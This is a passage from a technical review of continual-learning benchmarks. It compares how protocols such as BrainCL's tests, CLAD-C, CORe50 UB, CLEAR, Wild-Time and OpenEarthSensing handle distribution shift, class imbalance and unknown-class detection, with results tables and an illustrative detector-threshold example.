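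The case for simple benchmarks does not justify reporting only averages. Researchers can report accuracy for each class without extra training, because they have already tested every class. Testing more class orders requires new training runs, but researchers can learn more from a few orders by running every method on the same ones and publishing each result. On CUB-200, MOS and RanPAC both averaged about 89% over three random orders. On EDGE's hard order, MOS fell to 87.7% while RanPAC stayed at 89.3%, but MOS scored higher on the easy order. A user who cares most about the worst case would choose RanPAC despite the similar averages.

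## Have shift, imbalance and unknown classes been tested together?

Simple tests change one condition at a time, but in real use several can change at once. In one night, a wildlife camera might film a common deer in fog, a lynx when only five training images showed lynxes, and a species the system has never learned. Liu and colleagues tested their method, BrainCL, on all three problems.

### How BrainCL works

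BrainCL is a replay method that compresses the images it stores. For each task, it trains an encoder that turns an image $x$ into a short code $z$, and a decoder that rebuilds an approximate image $\hat x$ from the code. The encoder's loss is

$$\text{MSE}(\hat x,x)-\lambda\sum_i\log p(z_i).$$

The first term is the mean squared error of the rebuilt image. The second measures how much storage the code needs, because common code values take fewer bits than rare ones. BrainCL then discards the encoder and keeps the codes and the decoder. Each task has its own decoder, so later tasks can't overwrite it.

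Liu and colleagues' BrainCL trains on the new classes in two phases, modeled on wakefulness and sleep. In the wake phase, it freezes the feature layers and trains only the classifier on rebuilt images of the new classes. In the sleep phase, it moves the most typical codes of each class into long-term memory and trains the whole network on rebuilt images of old and new classes together.

The table gives average incremental accuracy and then final accuracy on clean images. Each dataset is split into ten tasks, and every method trains a ResNet-18 from scratch. MedMNIST here contains medical images in 40 classes.

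| Method | ImageNet-100 | CORe50 | MedMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 49.4, 39.6 | 51.7, 47.8 | 64.4, 54.7 |
| iCaRL | 61.4, 48.2 | 63.3, 53.3 | 69.8, 60.3 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 71.3, 63.5 | 69.6, 60.1 | 75.9, 66.7 |
| BrainCL | 78.7, 74.2 | 79.0, 78.4 | 83.3, 76.2 |
| Joint training | 84.2, 82.9 | 86.1, 86.8 | 86.3, 81.8 |

These are strong results, but much of the advantage may come from compression. On ImageNet-100, BrainCL uses 280 MB of extra memory and replay uses 287 MB. The replay figure matches the size of 2,000 uncompressed images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the rival methods apparently didn't compress their stored images. On MedMNIST, BrainCL keeps up to 1,000 images per class, compared with 20 for replay. Liu and colleagues had limited the training set to 1,000 images per class, so BrainCL could keep a compressed copy of all of it. Comparing BrainCL with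 a replay baseline that stored JPEG files would show how much the wake and sleep phases add.

### BrainCL's three robustness tests

For the shift test, Liu and colleagues trained each learner on clean ImageNet-100 images and tested it after every task on the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions. For the imbalance test, they trained on a long-tailed ImageNet-100, in which a large class has 1,000 images and a tail class has 5 (an imbalance ratio of 0.005). For the unknown-class test, they gave the learners inputs from classes outside the training set and scored familiarity by maximum softmax probability.

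BrainCL did best in all three. Liu and colleagues present these results as plots rather than tables, so the size of its lead is hard to compare with other work.

BrainCL's lead under corruption may partly reflect its higher accuracy on clean data. If every learner lost 40% of its final accuracy on ImageNet-100 to corruption, BrainCL would still lead Dynamically Expandable Representation by more than 6 points.

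BrainCL's training data may also include some damaged images. It trains only on reconstructed images, which can be slightly blurred or have compression artefacts, while the methods it is compared with train on the originals. If this helps, BrainCL's advantage should be larger for blur and JPEG compression than for fog.

The paper compares BrainCL with only a few baselines, none of them designed for long-tailed data or for detecting unknown classes. It also lists a lower starting learning rate for the baselines (0.001) than for BrainCL (0.1). A rate as low as 0.001 can leave a network undertrained when it is trained from scratch, although joint training still reached 84.2%, presumably with the same settings as the baselines.

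Liu and colleagues also ran the three tests separately. The model trained on long-tailed data did not have to recognise its rare classes in fog or tell them apart from unknown ones. The tests therefore show that one method can do well on each problem, but not that one trained model can handle all three at once.

### Driving and robotics streams

Recorded streams can mix some of these conditions without the experimenter arranging it. CLAD-C, the driving benchmark from Verwimp and colleagues, presents its 22,249 training objects in the order a car recorded them. The stream moves from city streets to highways and from day to night, and the weather changes. The mix of classes changes with the surroundings, since a highway at night has few pedestrians. Each class except cars is absent for part of the stream.

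The learner is not told when the task changes. Verwimp and colleagues test it at each switch between day and night, on images from other days and nights. The score is the mean per-class accuracy, averaged over these tests.

In a 2021 competition with 49 teams, the top three entries scored 68.6, 65.5 and 64.5, compared with 53.5 for the organisers' class-balanced replay. All three used replay and networks pretrained on ImageNet. The winners enlarged each object from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224, the size used in pretraining, and reported that this helped a lot, even though it adds no information. The entries differed in too many ways to tell which choices mattered most.

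A companion benchmark, CLAD-D, requires the learner to locate objects as well as name them. Its four stages are clear days in the city, highways, night and rain. Plain sequential training scored 59.8 on a standard detection measure, and the competition winner scored 74.7. The winning team found that replacing a ResNet-101 backbone with a Swin transformer cut forgetting from 14.3 points to 1.7. But the test covers only the four conditions used in training.

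*Continual Learning in Real-Life Applications* (Graffieti, Borghi and Maltoni, 2022) extends the winning CLAD-C entry. It uses the same driving dataset, Soda10M, which has about 15,000 cars but only 85 tricycles. It also introduces CORe50 UB, an unbalanced version of CORe50 whose largest class has 37% of the images and smallest about 1%. The learner updates after every ten images and can store about 5% of the stream.

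The method divides its memory equally among the classes. It also keeps images from the current drive in a temporary store and adds them to the main memory only when the drive ends, so replay always uses images from earlier conditions. The table shows the results of removing parts of the method. "All images" is the share of test images classified correctly, and "class mean" is the score used for CLAD-C.

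| Version | Soda10M, all images | Soda10M, class mean | CORe50 UB, all images | CORe50 UB, class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.9 | 70.8 | 79.5 | 69.7 |
| Memory not balanced by class | 88.1 | 66.0 | 76.5 | 63.7 |
| No temporary store | 86.0 | 69.3 | 79.7 | 67.3 |
| No replay | 81.6 | 56.6 | 46.7 | 26.6 |

On Soda10M, the full method classified almost 90% of the images correctly, but its mean accuracy across classes was 19 points lower. The choice of score can also change which version of the method looks better. On CORe50 UB, removing the temporary store slightly raised accuracy over all images but lowered the class mean by more than 2 points.

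Graffieti and colleagues also tested a learner with unlimited memory. Shuffling its training images raised the class mean by about 20% on Soda10M and 50% on CORe50 UB. Long runs of nearly identical images were therefore a serious problem even without a memory limit.

Both streams combine imbalance with changing conditions, but every test object belongs to a known class. The training data also covers the main kinds of conditions in the test data, such as day, night and rain in Soda10M.

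### Data that changes over the years

CLEAR and Wild-Time test learners on data newer than their training data. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) sorts Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014 into periods. Ten of the periods have labelled images, with 300 for each of eleven classes, including computers, cameras and cosplay. The classes stay the same and are equally common, but the objects change.

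Most continual-learning tests use images from the same period for training and testing. Lin and colleagues argue that this overstates performance, because a deployed system has to work on data from after its training period. Learning without Forgetting, the best method they trained from scratch, scored 77.8% on images from the current period and 75.7% on the next. The loss grows with time; a classifier trained on pretrained features from the first period scored 90% on that period and 82% on the last.

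Lin and colleagues test each model on the next period's images and then add those images to the training data. This leaves more data for training than a fixed split does, and it raised the next-period accuracy of the Learning without Forgetting method from 75.7% to 78.8%. However, it leaves no unseen images from earlier periods for measuring forgetting. Pretraining on 700,000 unlabelled earlier photographs helped much more, with the best method reaching 91.4% on the next period.

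*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to school portraits, satellite images, hospital records and text. In the main test, models train on data up to a fixed date and are tested only on later data. The table compares ordinary training, which shuffles all the earlier data, with two methods that train on it in chronological order. The figures are accuracies, except for hospital deaths, which are scored by AUROC.

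| Task | Ordinary training, earlier data | Ordinary training, later data | Plain sequential training, later data | Elastic weight consolidation, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of student in school portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Land use in satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 44.0 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
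| Topic of news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Field of research paper, from title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% from earlier to later data. The drops for ordinary training in this table are smaller, about 11.5 points or 15% of the starting score.

Continual-learning methods had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. They were better at classifying paper titles but much worse at classifying satellite images and predicting hospital deaths. Chronological training favours the most recent data, which helps when older examples have become misleading. For example, "neural network attack" was once typical of computer-security papers and later became common in machine-learning papers. Because the correct label for similar text has changed, the task includes concept shift, and some forgetting may be useful.

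The benchmark also reports accuracy in the worst later period. For ordinary training on the portraits, accuracy averaged 79.5% but was 63.1% in the worst period.

### Why the three demands can conflict

None of these streams requires a learner to reject unknown objects. Adding that requirement creates a conflict with recognizing known objects that are rare or seen in fog, because rarity, fog and unfamiliarity can all lower a learner's confidence.

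This example uses an invented detector whose familiarity scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in every group. Its threshold of 6.7 accepts 95% of clean images from common classes. The last column shows a lower threshold that accepts 95% of images of common animals in fog.

| Input | Correct response | Mean score | Accepted at 6.7 | Accepted at 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
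| Common known animal, clear | Accept | 10 | 95% | Over 99% |
| Rare known animal, clear | Accept | 7.5 | 65% | 97% |
| Common known animal, fog | Accept | 7 | 56% | 95% |
| Rare known animal, fog | Accept | 4.5 | 13% | 65% |
| Unknown animal, clear | Reject | 6 | 36% | 87% |

At the higher threshold, the detector rejects nearly half of the common animals in fog, and at the lower one it accepts 87% of the unknown animals. No threshold can reliably separate rare animals in fog from unknown animals, because the rare animals usually score lower.

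Testing shift, imbalance and unknown classes separately would miss most of their combined effect. The detector's AUROC is 92% on clear images of common animals but 30% on rare animals in fog, which is much worse than chance. An ordinary corruption test doesn't let the learner reject images, so it might show the learner classifying 80% of common animals in fog correctly. With a rejection threshold of 6.7, at most 56% of them could be classified correctly.

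Continual learners also tend to be less confident about old classes, so an animal could be at a disadvantage for three reasons: it is rare, it was learned in the first task, and it appears in fog.

A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. A detector that estimated a rare class's spread partly from similar classes, as ViRN does, might accept more unusual members of that class but also more unknown animals that resemble them.

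### Should a detector react to fog?

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that researchers had not agreed on what a detector should do with shifted images of known classes. Some tests left these images out, and others counted them as inputs to reject. Yang and colleagues argue that the detector should accept them, because machine learning is meant to generalise beyond the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a general benchmark for detectors, uses the same rule.

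Yang and colleagues also propose a score that tries to ignore style. It combines two probabilities, one based on high-level features, which reflect both content and style, and one based on low-level features, which reflect only style. If content and style are independent, dividing the first by the second cancels the style:

$$\frac{p(\text{content},\text{style})}{p(\text{style})}=p(\text{content}).$$

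Fog can break this assumption, because it hides some of the content as well as changing the style.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that systems also need to detect changes in appearance, such as those caused by fog. At night, a driving system may encounter only familiar types of object but still need a warning that its accuracy could fall. The two positions are compatible if a system gives separate warnings for unfamiliar objects and for poor conditions, which a single confidence score can't do.

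Common detectors do not reliably distinguish images of new classes from shifted images of known ones. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared the scores of seven detectors on both. None could reject a large share of the new-class images without also rejecting many shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly. This is stronger evidence of a conflict between detecting new classes and tolerating shift than low confidence on shifted images alone, because rejecting a shifted image is reasonable if the classifier would have misclassified it.

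### Shift, new classes and unknown classes in one dataset

*OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent collection of 157,674 images in 189 classes. The images come from five sources: two sets of colour satellite images, aerial photographs, multispectral images and infrared images. In the detection tests, a model learns 94 classes from one satellite set, and the other 95 serve as unknowns. In the incremental tests, a model receives either new classes in stages or images from one source after another. Each of these tests is run separately.

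*OpenHAIV* (Xiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used this dataset to measure how well detectors work under shift. The table shows AUROC for maximum softmax probability with a ResNet-50 that had learned 94 classes. The known and unknown images in each row come from the same source, so the detector can't separate them by style.

| Source of test images | Near unknown classes | Far unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
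| Satellite, same set as training | 88.4 | 93.9 |
| Satellite, different set | 66.5 | 78.4 |
| Aerial | 54.4 | 56.9 |
| Multispectral | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| Infrared | 61.5 | 65.4 |

On aerial photographs, detection was only slightly better than chance. Other detectors had the same problem. ViM, for example, which also uses the network's features, fell from 90.4% to 50.7% on near classes. These figures don't show how many shifted images of known classes the network could still classify, so some of its low confidence may have been justified.

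The model in this test learned all its classes at once. *OpenHAIV* uses a continual learner in a different experiment. After learning 94 classes, the system receives unlabelled images of both known and new classes. A detector picks out the images that seem new, a clustering method groups them into classes, and the learner trains on the groups.

Accuracy fell from 91.3% on the first 94 classes to between 29% and 51% on all 189, depending on the method. Xiang and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the automatically collected training data. Forgetting and the larger number of classes could also have contributed. A run with correct labels for the new classes would help separate these causes.

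Better detection did not always lead to better learning. ViM handled both known and unknown images more accurately than maximum softmax probability, yet the learner iCaRL finished at 33.8% with ViM and 50.3% with softmax. This experiment combines new classes with imperfect detection, but it doesn't include a change of source because all the images come from the satellite set.

The dataset would allow a combined test. An experimenter could train a model on satellite images in stages, with some classes cut to a few examples each, and after each stage test it on aerial photographs of classes it had and had not learned.

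### The protocols compared

The table lists the main protocols covered so far. Of these, only BrainCL's evaluation tests a continual learner on shift, imbalance and unknown classes, and it tests them separately.

| Protocol | What changes | When tested | Main score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | Classes arrive in stages | After each task | Final or average incremental accuracy | Shift, imbalance, unknown classes |
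| CIFAR-100-C | Damage to test images | After each task or at the end | Accuracy on damaged images | Imbalance, unknown classes |
| LIBERO-Plus | Camera, lighting, layout and other scene details | After each task | Success rate, negative backward transfer | Imbalance, unfamiliar tasks |
| Patch experiment | A small mark on one class's training images | Just after that class and at the end | Accuracy on that class | Shifted test images, imbalance, unknown classes |
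| Continually Changing Corruptions | Image damage, gradually | On every batch during use | Average accuracy | New classes, imbalance, unknown classes |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | Training images per class | After each task | Average incremental accuracy | Shift, unknown classes |
| OpenCIL | Unknown images from other datasets | After each task | AUROC, FPR95 | Shifted known images, imbalance |
| Gupta and colleagues' benchmark | Later tasks' classes serve as unknowns | After each task except the last | AUROC | Shifted known images, imbalance |
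| EDGE | Order of classes | After the last task | Accuracy on easy, random and hard orders | Shift, imbalance, unknown classes |
| BrainCL's tests | Image damage, class sizes and unknown classes, separately | After each task or at the end | Accuracy, AUROC | Any combination of the three |
| CLAD-C | Roads, light, weather and class frequencies | At each day-night switch | Class-averaged accuracy | Unknown classes |
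| CORe50 UB | Backgrounds, light and class frequencies | After each recording period | Class-averaged accuracy | Unknown classes |
| CLEAR | Look of objects over a decade | On the next period | Accuracy | Imbalance, new and unknown classes |
| Wild-Time | Images, records and text over the years | On later periods | Average and worst-period score | Unknown classes |
| OpenEarthSensing | Image source, new classes and unknown classes | After training or after each stage | Accuracy, AUROC | Shift and unknown classes for a continual learner |
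| Full-spectrum detection | Shifted known images and unknown classes, together | Once, after training | AUROC | Learning in stages, imbalance |
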